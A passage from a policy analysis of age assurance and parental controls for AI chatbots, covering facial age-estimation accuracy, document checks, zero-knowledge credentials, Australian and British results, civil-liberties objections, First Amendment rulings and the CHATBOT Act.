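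Error rates can vary widely by region of birth. An algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics had one of the better overall records, but at a threshold of 25 it passed 22% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa, against about 2% of those born in Eastern Europe. An older Dermalog algorithm passed 7% of the West African group and 31% of the Eastern European group. Facial estimation doesn't consistently fail any one group, so a service would need to test the algorithm it buys on people like its users.

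The evidence on skin tone itself is contradictory and comes mainly from Australia, where the government paid for a large trial of age-check products. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* quotes the trial as finding "increased false positives for users with darker skin tones or aged 16-20". Yet the final report also stated that there was no significant evidence that error rates differed systematically between skin-tone groups. The Guardian then analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, as Biometric Update reported in *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The size of the regional gaps in NIST's much larger dataset makes the final report's statement harder to believe than the findings of bias.

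### Identity documents with a face match

A document check takes the user's age from an identity document instead of estimating it. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a live selfie. Software reads the date of birth and compares the selfie with the portrait on the document, so that a teenager can't simply use a parent's licence. This comparison is face recognition, which the selfie-only method does not need.

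OpenAI's arrangement with Persona is fairly typical. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a selfie, a document or both. The document must show the user's name, birth date and photograph, but the user may cover its number. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives the date of birth, or an age prediction if the user gave only a selfie, and never receives the images.

Some providers, however, were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age, according to preliminary findings from the Australian trial, which Biometric Update covered in *Private, effective age verification is possible*. The trial's evaluators considered this an unnecessary and disproportionate collection of data.

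A genuine document gives the exact birthday, which eliminates the large errors around age 18. The remaining problems are fraud and exclusion. A teenager might use a forged document, borrow one from an older sibling who looks similar, or feed the camera a manipulated video. An adult without a valid document cannot pass, so a document check works better as a second step than as the only one. The Australian trial's volume on combined methods, *Part F*, covers how such fallbacks can reduce error rates.

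But the document check can let in more minors than the face scan. In the example above, Regula's algorithm at 25 passes 1,025 minors and sends 98,975 to the document check. If 5% of those got through with a sibling's licence or a forgery (an invented rate), about 4,950 more minors would get in. Vendors compete on the accuracy of face estimation because NIST publishes a ranking, but the weakest part of the system may be the document check, for which there is no comparable public figure.

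Some of the challenged adults would also decline to show a document. If 5% of the 113,400 did, 5,670 adults would stay in the teen version or leave the service.

### Reusable credentials and zero-knowledge proofs

A reusable credential lets a person use several restricted services without scanning a passport for each one. One organisation checks the person's age by any of the methods above, then issues a digitally signed statement, such as "over 18", which the person keeps on a phone and presents to other services.

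Several companies sell versions of this. Yoti offers one-time and reusable tokens, according to *Part A*, the main report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial. One Click Group, another trial participant, ties an encrypted token to the device and uses face recognition to link it to its owner. k-ID's OpenAge stores the result in a passkey, a cryptographic key that the device's owner unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN.

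With the simplest kind of credential, the phone shows every website the same signed statement, so two websites can compare signatures and tell that they have the same visitor. The issuer may also learn which websites the person visits, if each one has to contact it to confirm that the credential is valid.

One way to fix this is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a state has issued a digital driving licence and signed it with its private key. To check that the user is an adult, a chatbot sends the user's phone a random number that it has not used before. The phone then computes a proof of roughly this statement: "I hold a licence with a valid signature from this state, and the birth date on it is at least 18 years before today."

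The phone uses the licence and the signature to compute the proof but does not send them. The chatbot checks the proof using the state's public key, today's date and its own random number. A valid proof shows that the statement is true but reveals nothing about the name or the birthday. Someone without a suitable licence has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof, and the random number stops anyone from reusing a recorded one. Each proof looks different, so two websites cannot match them.

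This method probably fits the White House's phrase "privacy protective" best, but it does not make the original check more accurate. If a 17-year-old passes a face scan and receives an "over 18" credential, every service that accepts the credential will treat them as an adult.

A proof also shows only that the phone holds a valid credential. A teenager can use someone else's unlocked phone, and an adult could run a website that generates proofs for strangers. The privacy protection makes such a website harder to catch, because nobody can see that thousands of proofs come from one licence. Designers can limit how many proofs a credential produces, or require a new face or fingerprint match each time, but either measure reduces privacy or convenience.

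### Results from Australia and Britain

The Australian trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The methods included document checks, age estimates from faces and hand movements, and inference from existing information. The evaluators judged them against international criteria and concluded that age assurance can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively" and faces no substantial technological barrier. They made no policy recommendations.

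This finding shows that workable products exist, but not that each one was accurate enough for every purpose. The trial report accepted that errors around the age limit were inevitable and that services would need other methods to correct them, as Identity Week noted in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban*. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia called the headline conclusion an aspiration rather than a fact that applied to all the methods, and pointed to significant gaps and margins of error. One member of the trial's advisory board had resigned in August 2025 over the preliminary report and how the project publicised it.

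Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. The following month eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts identified as belonging to under-16s. That is clearly a large effect, but the figure is for accounts, and one child may have had several. It also leaves out children the platforms failed to identify.

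In Britain, websites with pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, found that daily use of VPN apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country, roughly doubled soon afterwards and then declined. Many of those users were probably adults who did not want to show a document or their face, so the figure is poor evidence of how many children got around the checks. But the increase suggests that a national rule can lead people to evade age checks even when the checks are accurate.

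Neither country's figures are specific to chatbots. A social media platform can look for clues about age in a user's friends and photographs, but a new chatbot account may contain only a few typed questions. American states with their own laws would also each face the VPN problem, whereas a federal law would at least stop users from avoiding the rules by appearing to be in another state.

### How the age-check industry responded

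Biometric Update welcomed the framework as good for the companies it covers. It expected Yoti, Paravision and Incode to do well because facial estimation is quick and does not require a document. For riskier uses, it named iProov and FaceTec, which specialise in liveness checks. It thought Persona and Socure were well placed to combine several methods, and k-ID could also benefit from its reusable credential. It predicted that Apple and Google would gain in the long run, while firms that depend on document uploads would lose.

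Those predictions were the publication's own. The companies' public statements from around that time were more general. On 3 March 2026, more than two weeks before the framework appeared, ROC (2026) said in an announcement about its NIST results that age assurance was "becoming foundational to digital trust".

Dawson, representing the vendors' trade association, the Age Verification Providers Association, had called the Australian trial's final report a "scalable blueprint for global markets" and welcomed growing recognition of the technology. Biometric Update's *AVPA laud findings from age assurance tech trial* also includes a proposal that using a certified product should be a sufficient defence against lawsuits and enforcement. This would be consistent with the White House's warning about open-ended liability. It would also give every AI company a strong reason to buy a certified product,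 and it would protect the company even when the product made mistakes.

The White House framework only recommended that Congress create a duty to determine users' ages, and only for services that minors are likely to use. The text therefore does not support Biometric Update's coverage, which called age assurance "a baseline requirement for AI" in the headline and stated that AI platforms "must determine user age" under the framework.

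The article's prediction that the policy "favors fast, passive, repeatable age signals" is also an inference. Parental attestation, the White House's one example, does not require buying anything from Yoti. If Congress accepted it as sufficient, most of the benefit would go to Apple and Google. Vendors would gain much more from a law that required proof of age from adults too. The publication did caution that the policy would probably look different in practice.

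State laws, foreign rules and the fear of lawsuits give AI companies reasons to check ages without a new federal statute, so demand for these products does not depend on the White House framework. OpenAI was using Persona two months before the framework was published.

Ambrose (2026) argues against age checks for all chatbot users in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She wants Congress to require operating systems to offer an optional "child flag" that parents could switch on. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbots would not have to collect more personal information. Like other parental settings, the flag would miss children whose parents never switch it on. Predicting age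 from behaviour could catch some of those children, but it would also mistake some adults for children.

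## Privacy and free-speech objections to age checks

Many civil-liberties groups share Ambrose's objection that a rule about children would make adults prove their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) goes furthest, opposing all forms of age verification, a term it uses for face scans and guesses based on behaviour as well as document checks.

### The case against checking everyone

EFF bases its argument on the fact that a service cannot identify its underage users without learning something about everyone else. As EFF writes in *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026), age verification "applies to all users". On the hypothetical chatbot with a million users, nine adults would go through the first check for every minor, so any harm from the check would fall mainly on people the law isn't meant to protect.

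EFF warns that age checks create databases that can be "breached, misused, or demanded by governments". Government demands get less attention than hacking, but they matter more for a chatbot than for most websites. A company that knows a user only by an email address can't tell an investigator much about who she is. If it also has a scan of her driving licence, an investigator with a subpoena can link her name to months of conversations, which may include questions about an abortion or an unpaid tax bill.

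Document checks also exclude some adults. EFF points out that millions of people have no government identity document, or have one with outdated information such as an old address. But a licence with an old address still shows the right birth date, so a check would exclude fewer people than EFF's wording suggests.

The remaining premise is that people who have identified themselves ask fewer questions. A teacher who has shown a chatbot her licence might avoid asking it about a sexually transmitted infection, and a civil servant might avoid asking about joining a protest, although both questions are lawful. The evidence for this prediction is indirect. The jump in VPN use when Britain's age checks began suggests that many adults dislike identifying themselves, but those checks were for pornography. Many chatbot users already sign in with their usual email address and pay by card, so they have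 less anonymity to lose.

All of these premises apply to a passport scan for every user, but they have much less force against parental attestation.

### Reclaim The Net's "ID mandate"

Reclaim The Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship and surveillance, attacked the White House framework as an "ID mandate". That charge depends on an inference, because the framework names no identity document and its only example of an age check is a parent's statement.

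Presumably the reasoning is that if Congress requires AI services to establish age, they can't take a user's word, because any child can lie. They could take a parent's word, but they would have to know that the person is an adult and the child's parent. On this reasoning, documents are the dependable way to show either, and since a service doesn't know in advance who is a child, adults without children would have to produce them too.

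McGarry (2026), who otherwise liked the framework, supports the point about parents. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* repeats the view of his organisation, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, that establishing who is a child's parent would "inevitably require" intrusive data gathering. "Inevitably" is too strong, since California's operating-system law requires no such proof, but the Texas rule on legal authority shows that legislators sometimes impose the kind of requirement McGarry fears.

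The White House leaves open how a service must treat users who have no parent to vouch for their age, as adults generally won't. If the law lets the service treat everyone without a parent's statement as an adult, no adult has to show anything, but a child can get in by skipping the statement. If the service must treat these users as minors, every adult who wants the full version has to prove their age somehow, and some will have to use a document. Only the second kind of law would come close to an ID mandate, and even then a face scan or a credit card might be enough.

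Kratsios's remarks to The Daily Signal fit the first kind better, since he talked about parents approving apps and managing accounts. But supporters of the framework have also read it as a call for stronger checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) praises the framework for pushing Congress towards "a national approach to age verification", because such laws are especially hard to implement state by state.

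Both versions of Hawley's GUARD Act are more specific than the White House's sentence. The original would have required every user of a covered chatbot to create an account and verify their age before using it, according to the Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a lawyer at The Future of Free Speech quoted by the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown, objected that it would burden "every adult, not just minors". The revised version covers only AI companions and allows more methods of verification, though EFF still considers these methods invasive.

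Reclaim The Net's reading has some historical support as a forecast. Molly Buckley of EFF writes on Techdirt that lawmakers who backed age checks a few years ago insisted they were targeting only adult content. Several states are now trying to ban young people from social media entirely. By April 2026, more than half of the states had passed some kind of age-verification law for online platforms, according to EFF (2026).

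NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok, made a similar criticism on the day the framework came out. In *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, its policy director called the document a positive step but cautioned Congress against "ID mandates". NetChoice has a financial interest, since its members would have to pay for the checks, but its description of the framework is more accurate than Reclaim The Net's because it treats an ID mandate as something Congress might add.

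NetChoice also praised the framework's free-speech section, which would do little to prevent such a mandate. In that section, the White House asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies to ban or alter content for "partisan or ideological agendas", and to give Americans redress when agencies try to censor AI platforms. Age checks restrict who can use a chatbot rather than what it may say, and the section doesn't address restrictions on who can use one.

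EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) seem to have published no detailed response to the framework's age-check proposal, and have concentrated on bills and court cases. The ACLU criticised a later draft AI bill in the House over preemption. EPIC, a privacy group, responded to the framework and called its recommendations "vague and conceptual".

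### What a service "should have known"

Congress could also pass laws that lead companies to check users' ages without explicitly requiring it. EFF calls such laws "implicit age verification mandates". Its argument concerns the legal test for what a company knows about a user's age.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, explains that many newer bills replace the "actual knowledge" test in the federal children's privacy law with constructive knowledge. Under that test, a company has duties towards a young user if it ought to have known the user's age, even if it didn't. The KIDS Act, a package of online-safety bills that the House passed in 2026, uses this test in its revised Kids Online Safety Act. Services must give special protections to any user they know, or "should have known", is under 17. The revised act also states that it should not be read as requiring age verification. Another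 part of the package, the SAFE BOTS Act, applies the "should have known" test to certain chatbot features.

EFF (2026) calls the disclaimer hollow. It stops a regulator from punishing a company simply for having no age check, but it doesn't remove the liability for getting a user's age wrong. Suppose a sixteen-year-old never tells a chatbot her age and comes to harm, and her family sues. A court would decide whether the company should have known her age. The logs contain her questions about geometry homework and a first driving lesson, so the company would be taking a risk if it replied that it never looked. The company can't predict who will sue, so to be safe it has to assess every user's age in advance.

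The Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard* adds that companies will choose whichever method an enforcer would see as least risky, even if another would better protect users' privacy. This is likely to affect small companies most, because they can least afford a court case over what "should have known" means.

EFF argues convincingly that companies would be under pressure to estimate users' ages, but less convincingly that they would be under pressure to check identity documents. Under a negligence standard, a court considers what a reasonable company would have done, and it might well accept predicting age from behaviour if most large chatbots do so. Prediction doesn't require identity documents, though it does give companies a reason to analyse conversations more closely. A company can also avoid determining ages by giving every user the protections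 meant for minors, as California's SB 1119 allows, if it is willing to take features away from adults.

A company could also carry out part of the White House's plan without asking users' ages, by switching on the protections against sexual exploitation and self-harm for everybody. The requirement to ask would come from the plan's separate sentence on age assurance.

### Breaches and how to hold less data

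In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had been using the photographs to handle appeals about users' ages. The attackers claimed to have many more of them, but Discord denied this.

Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, had lost about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that July. Tea used the images to check that its users were women, but age checks can rely on the same kind of material. The company had promised in its privacy policy to delete each selfie as soon as the check was over. In 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, a specialist firm that checked identities for TikTok and X, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year.

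The usual reply is to require deletion. Persona, for example, has a seven-day limit for OpenAI. On the hypothetical chatbot, Regula's algorithm would send 113,400 adults to a document check. If those checks were spread evenly over a year, a seven-day limit would leave the images of about 2,200 people in storage at any time. A company that kept everything would have images of all 113,400 by the end of the year. The benefit would be much smaller in the first week of a new law, when everyone has to verify at once.

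But Tea had promised deletion, and Discord's leak came from appeals, where a dispute can give staff reason to keep a document longer. A useful rule would have to cover contractors and appeals as well as the first check, and someone would have to audit compliance.

Another way to address the privacy objection is to run the check on the user's device. The phone estimates age from a selfie and sends the service only the result, so there is no central store of faces to steal. But the user controls the phone and may be able to tamper with the software or feed it a false image.

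A third approach is to send only an age range, as Apple's and Google's signals do, or a zero-knowledge proof that the user is an adult. EFF rejects all of these approaches, arguing that no method is "both privacy protective and accurate" and that every system makes users hand over sensitive information linking their offline identity to their online activity. The first claim is close to right for systems in use today, since the methods that collect the least data tend to rely on an unverified statement of age. The second is too broad, because a well-designed zero-knowledge proof wouldn't create that link. EFF's remaining objection is that people without a suitable licence can't use such a system.

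Public Knowledge's *Weighing in on the Age Verification Debate* proposes limiting any age-check mandate to features that pose a heightened risk. The group would prefer no mandate but expects one. On a chatbot, this limit could mean a check before sexual role-play but none before a question about chemistry. Most adults would never be checked, but those who were would leave a record that they had asked for sexual role-play, which is more embarrassing than a record of using a chatbot.

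### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

Any age-check law must also comply with the First Amendment. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government only has to show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

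The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires a website to verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The pornography industry's trade association sued and lost 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states' power to keep such material from children includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. He treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to the ACLU's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to speech that the Constitution protects for them.

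Thomas's reasoning depends on the state's power to keep the material from children, a power it lacks for most speech. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that a state can't create new categories of speech to withhold from them just because it thinks the speech is harmful. A general-purpose chatbot mostly produces homework help, recipes and computer code, which a fifteen-year-old has as much right to read as an adult. A law that required an age check for all of it would therefore lack the justification that the Texas law had.

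This is why Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, describes the decision as narrow. Hutnik and Pruden (2025), in *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards*, agree that it is probably narrow, but think the Court's analysis raises questions about other age-check laws.

The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that the ruling reaches much further. It relies on a passage Thomas quoted from the Federalist Papers, which says that a general power includes every particular power needed to carry it out. This principle helps a legislature only where it already has the general power. It might support age checks for a chatbot built for sexual role-play, but it offers much less support for checks on one that helps with essays. The one-third test would also be awkward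 to apply to a product that writes its content on request.

### Rulings on app stores and social media

Lower courts disagree on how far to extend *Paxton*. The federal judge in Austin who blocked Texas's app-store law contrasted it with the pornography law, which covers material that lacks First Amendment protection for children. He wrote in the opinion, available on FindLaw, that the means had to be consistent with the First Amendment however compelling the policy concerns were. The appeals court then paused his order and predicted that Texas would probably win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*.

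*Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Court declined to intervene on 6 July 2026. The order is limited evidence that the law is constitutional, because it decides only whether the state may enforce the law while the case continues. In August 2025, the Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

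Another appeals court sided with Ohio in June 2026 over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, who opposes such laws, wrote on Techdirt that the judges had fallen for a moral panic. The decision matters for EFF's knowledge argument because EFF lists Ohio's law among the implicit mandates, which lead to age checks without openly requiring them. Courts may uphold other laws of this kind.

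Other states have lost in court. On 27 February 2026, a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). That ruling is preliminary too. California did better in August, when a judge refused to block its law on addictive feeds for minors. In his view, a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

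Nebraska's case is probably the most useful for anyone drafting a law from the White House's list. In June 2026, the judge blocked the state's requirements for age verification and parental consent, but left in place a duty to provide a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)). If other courts rule the same way, the framework's parental tools would be more likely than its age checks to survive a court challenge.

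### Whether chatbots are different

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an age-check law for chatbots. The R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argues that there is ample precedent against blanket age verification outside narrow exceptions. That claim seems overconfident given the Texas and Ohio appeals, though neither case involved a law that required age checks for every chatbot.

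A government defending such a law could argue that a chatbot's output isn't speech. In a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot, the judge observed that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots. The judge was faulting the company's argument early in a product liability case, so the remark is a weak basis for a general rule.

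In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) takes the opposite view, that the First Amendment protects AI outputs. He says it also protects people who use AI, including their rights to receive information and to speak anonymously. Users' rights seem the better basis for a challenge, because a person typing a question is plainly speaking, whether or not the AI's reply is protected.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects several of the White House's child-safety proposals to face significant legal challenges if Congress enacts them (*Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation*, 2026). A statute that accepted a parent's statement of a child's age and treated everyone else as an adult would be easier to defend than one that made adults prove their age, but it would miss more children.

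## Parental controls on AI services

Besides age checks, the White House wants Congress to give parents tools to manage privacy settings, screen time, content exposure and account controls. All four come from phones and social media, and they work differently on a chatbot, which generates its content on request.

### The four settings on a chatbot

Controls on content exposure change the most when applied to chatbots. On a film service, each film is rated before a child sees it, so a parent can block everything above a certain rating. A chatbot's replies can't be rated in advance, so software has to assess each question and reply as it comes, and it will sometimes be wrong. For example, a filter has to distinguish a fourteen-year-old who needs to discuss suicide to write about *Romeo and Juliet* from one who is in danger. Google warns parents that the filters on Gemini, its chatbot, are "not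 perfect" and that a child may see things the parent wouldn't want them to see.

Screen time is easy to count, but parents learn less from it on an AI chatbot than on a video app, because an hour of algebra and an hour of romantic role-play look the same. A limit on the Gemini app alone might also miss much of a child's use, because Gemini can appear on top of other apps and inside Google Messages (Oberoi, 2026, *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*).

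Privacy settings on a social network mostly determine who can see a child's posts, while those on a chatbot determine whether the company may train its models on the child's conversations and what the chatbot remembers between conversations. Memory also affects safety. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that a chatbot that remembers less about a user has less chance of forming a relationship with them.

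"Account controls" is the vaguest of the four. It could mean letting parents approve an account, switch off features such as voice or web browsing, block purchases, or read the conversations. Kratsios told The Daily Signal that he wanted parents to "see, feel, and understand what their children are up to". That goes further than setting limits, but it leaves open whether parents should be able to read the conversations.

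### How a parent gets connected

OpenAI's parental controls are for teenagers. To link their accounts, the parent or the teenager sends an invitation by email or phone, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent, so separated parents have to decide which one will manage the account.

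Google lets children under 13 use Gemini only after a parent turns it on in Family Link, and it emails the parent when the child first opens it. A parent can add supervision to a teenager's existing Google account if the teenager agrees.

Meta extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app worldwide in October 2026, as reported in MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had already given parents on its social networks some information about their teenagers' use of the assistant.

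In March 2025, Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they said. In November 2025, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. That ban makes the company's age check much more important than any parental setting.

### What a parent can change

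A parent whose ChatGPT account is linked to a teenager's can switch off voice, image generation, memory and the use of the teenager's conversations to train models. The parent can also stop ChatGPT's work agent from visiting websites, and set quiet hours during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT. OpenAI does not list a daily time limit. A parent may also be able to turn off the filter for sensitive content, which would weaken the teenager's protections.

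Many parents will never change ChatGPT's default settings, which leave training on, memory on in most places, and no quiet hours set. If a parent links the accounts and does nothing else, the child's conversations can be used for training. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* recommends switching off training and memory, and warns that parents new to ChatGPT may struggle to find the settings.

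Gemini's main parental control is a single switch, which Oberoi calls "all or nothing". In November 2026 he found text for a daily Gemini time limit in the code of the latest version of Google's app. Google was apparently still working on the feature and may never release it. Family Link also lets parents limit total time on a device and block particular websites in Chrome.

Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) described a plan to let parents block individual AI characters or turn off private chats with all of them, while leaving the general assistant on. Meta then paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026 while it redesigned them, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Like Character.AI, Meta made the decision before parents had much chance to make it themselves.

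OpenAI and Google now let parents change settings by asking a chatbot. OpenAI asks the parent to approve each change before it takes effect. Google announced its version, which runs on Gemini, on 1 December 2026 (Brooks 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). This should help parents who can't find the right menu, but not those who don't try to change the settings.

### What a parent can see

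OpenAI sends parents only limited safety notifications, for example about a serious self-harm concern, and doesn't let them read a teenager's conversations. Google shows a parent which apps a supervised teenager uses and for how long, but not past searches or browsing history. According to *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026), in November 2026 Gemini had no way to report chat content to parents.

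Meta shows parents more, including the topics a teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past seven days (CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026)), but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). One category, "Health and Wellbeing", includes fitness, physical health and mental health. A mother who sees "mental health" has a reason to ask her son about it, but she can't tell from the topic whether he was working on a psychology assignment or describing his own panic attacks.

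### Unlinking, logging out and second accounts

A teenager can unlink their ChatGPT account from a parent's at any time. OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notifications. The teenager stays on the teen version, which OpenAI applies whether or not a parent is involved (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Google makes it harder for teenagers to end supervision. A teenager who agreed to supervision on an existing account can end it, but Google notifies the parent and locks the teenager's supervised Android devices for 24 hours. Google also changed the rule for supervised children who reach 13. It used to email them to say they would soon be able to remove supervision. *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes a backlash from parents, after which Google began to require a parent's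 approval first.

Most teenagers can avoid parental controls without unlinking their accounts by using the service without the linked account. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024, and a visitor without an account has no linked parent. Google lets people use some features of Gemini's website without signing in, but its added filters for minors apply only to signed-in users. Blocking the site in Chrome prevents this on a supervised device, but a teenager could still use the site on a friend's laptop.

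Opening a second account is almost as easy. Soon after OpenAI launched its controls in autumn 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. OpenAI has since added age prediction, which might put the new account in the teen version, but the quiet hours would not apply to it. The parent would not be notified either, because the old account would still be linked.

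### Evidence on use and effect

None of these companies appears to have published how many families use its chatbot controls, so the best evidence comes from social media. The clearest figure is from Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, who told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. At the same rate, 98% of a chatbot's users under 18 would have only the default protections.

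According to The Daily Signal, an internal company document similarly stated that user research showed families did not use TikTok's parental controls. The document added that the controls did not address parents' main concerns, including "inappropriate content, offensive interactions, and lack of privacy". The Daily Signal gives no sample size or rate of use, so this supports Snap's figure but does not make it more precise.

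Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents for an internal Meta study called Project MYST. The study found little association between parents' supervision and how well teenagers said they managed their own social media use. The Daily Signal summarises it as finding that supervision and controls had minimal impact on children's use of social media.

"Impact" is too strong a word for that result, because parents may impose limits on children who already have a problem. If the limits then help a little, supervised and unsupervised teenagers could look much the same in a survey, even though the controls work. To distinguish this from controls having no effect, researchers would have to offer controls to some families at random and compare the results, or at least follow the same families over time. The study is still evidence against any claim that supervision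 has a large and obvious benefit.

The findings on the use of parental controls probably also apply to chatbots. A parent too busy to set up Snapchat's controls is unlikely to find time for ChatGPT's, and a family with children on four services has four sets of controls to learn. Device-level controls such as Family Link reduce that work, but while they can block a chatbot or limit its hours, they can't change how it replies.

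The findings on effect carry over less well from social media to chatbots, because the differences between them could make controls either more or less effective. Teenagers stay on Instagram partly because their friends are there, which no setting can change, whereas a parent can change a chatbot itself by turning off memory or voice. But a teenager who abandons a ChatGPT account to evade controls loses little more than old conversations, while one who abandons an Instagram account loses their followers. A randomised trial of chatbot controls would be fairly cheap for a company to run, and Congress would learn more from it than from another survey about social media.

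### Who should carry the burden

Moms for Liberty, a parental-rights group, welcomed the framework's emphasis on parents, especially the tools for privacy, content and screen time. In the group's *Parents First in AI*, its chief executive, Tina Descovich, said that parents "must hold the keys to the AI toolbox". The group's argument is mainly about who has the right to decide. Low use of the controls doesn't refute it, because parents can have a right they seldom exercise.

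Ambrose argues, more practically, that parental controls handle differences between families and children better than bans or age checks for everyone. She wants companies to make the controls easy to find and understand, and advises legislators not to regulate time limits themselves. Her argument is persuasive for families who use the controls, because a parent who knows that her son is fifteen, anxious and good at mathematics can choose better settings for him than legislators can.

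Clare Morell, a technology scholar at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, has told Congress that parental controls are "extremely limited in the protection and oversight they can provide" against predators and dangerous content online. Child-safety advocates who share her view object that relying on controls shifts the work from technology companies to parents, who are often poorly equipped for it. A company knows which of its features cause trouble and can change them for every child at once, while a parent has to learn about the feature, find the setting, and notice if the child has opened another account.

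The evidence favours Morell's view of how much protection optional controls provide, but it doesn't show that companies should stop offering them. She and Ambrose disagree less than they seem to about a service that starts every child on strict settings and lets parents relax them. The harder disagreement is over who should choose the default settings. The White House asks Congress to give parents tools but doesn't mention defaults, although its separate point on safety features would put some of the work on companies.

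### The CHATBOT Act

The most detailed federal bill on parental controls is the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on 28 April 2026 with the Democrat Brian Schatz and two other senators. The committee later approved an amended version that keeps the bill's main structure and adds duties on content.

As introduced, the bill applies to services whose primary function is an open-ended chatbot and excludes customer-service bots and educational products. The Meta AI app would clearly be covered, but Meta AI inside Instagram arguably would not, because Instagram is not primarily a chatbot.

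A company that knows a user is under 13 would have to require a "family account". For users aged 13 to 17, it would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before the teenager opened an account, and offer the parent an optional family account. If the parent later withdrew consent, the company would have to disable the account. The consent requirement wouldn't cover teenagers who use a chatbot without an account, because it applies when a teenager creates one.

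Through a family account, a parent could limit the child's time, turn off rewards, notifications and purchases, and decide how long the chatbot keeps what the child has typed. The parent would also get alerts about attempts to bypass the settings. The parent could read a full record of the child's conversations and use tools to analyse it "at scale", which is the largest change from current practice. Every setting would start at its most protective level, which for time limits would presumably mean no time at all, but the bill doesn't specify this.

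Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that some parents supervise closely while others set general rules, and that Congress would replace this variety with a single monitoring system. He also objects to applying a consent rule designed for children under 13 to high-school students, who need no permission to borrow a library book or search Google. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* similarly argues that the bill would fix one product design in law.

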